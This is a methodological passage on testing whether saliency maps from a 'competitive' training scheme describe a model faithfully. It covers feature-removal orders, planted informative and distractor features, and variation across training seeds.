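Removing features from both models, once in the order given by each map, separates the quality of a map from a model's tolerance for missing features. If the competitive model loses less accuracy with both orders, it tolerates missing features better. If removing features in the competitive map's order causes the larger loss in both models, that map ranks highly the features that both depend on, although two accurate models may depend on different features.

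Both models should then be retrained, with the same competition settings, on data containing a planted feature that is informative about the label. Adding a second feature that looks similar but is unrelated to the label would show whether competition removes irrelevant features or just highlights fewer features. Deleting the informative feature should reduce accuracy to the level expected without it, which would confirm that the model used it.

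One training run of each model is not enough, because results can vary widely between runs. In the test with articles in two halves of a review, one of Zhou and colleagues' attention models focused entirely on the informative articles, but over 11 runs the average share on those articles was only 15.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Different data splits don't replace different seeds, because they measure another source of variation. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models* (Rizzo, Conati and colleagues, 2022) compared learned attention with frozen random weights on four splits and corrected its significance tests for multiple comparisons. It also measured how much the two sets of weights differed, since swapping nearly identical weights can't reveal whether the model uses them.

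Studies should report accuracy with every score, because a model that has become worse at its task may also be easier to explain. If applying a cutoff to the ordinary model's map works as well as using the competitive model's map, there is no reason to retrain for the sake of the explanation. If the competitive map does better on planted features and against matched random maps, across seeds and at similar accuracy, then training has produced a model that a short list of features describes more faithfully.
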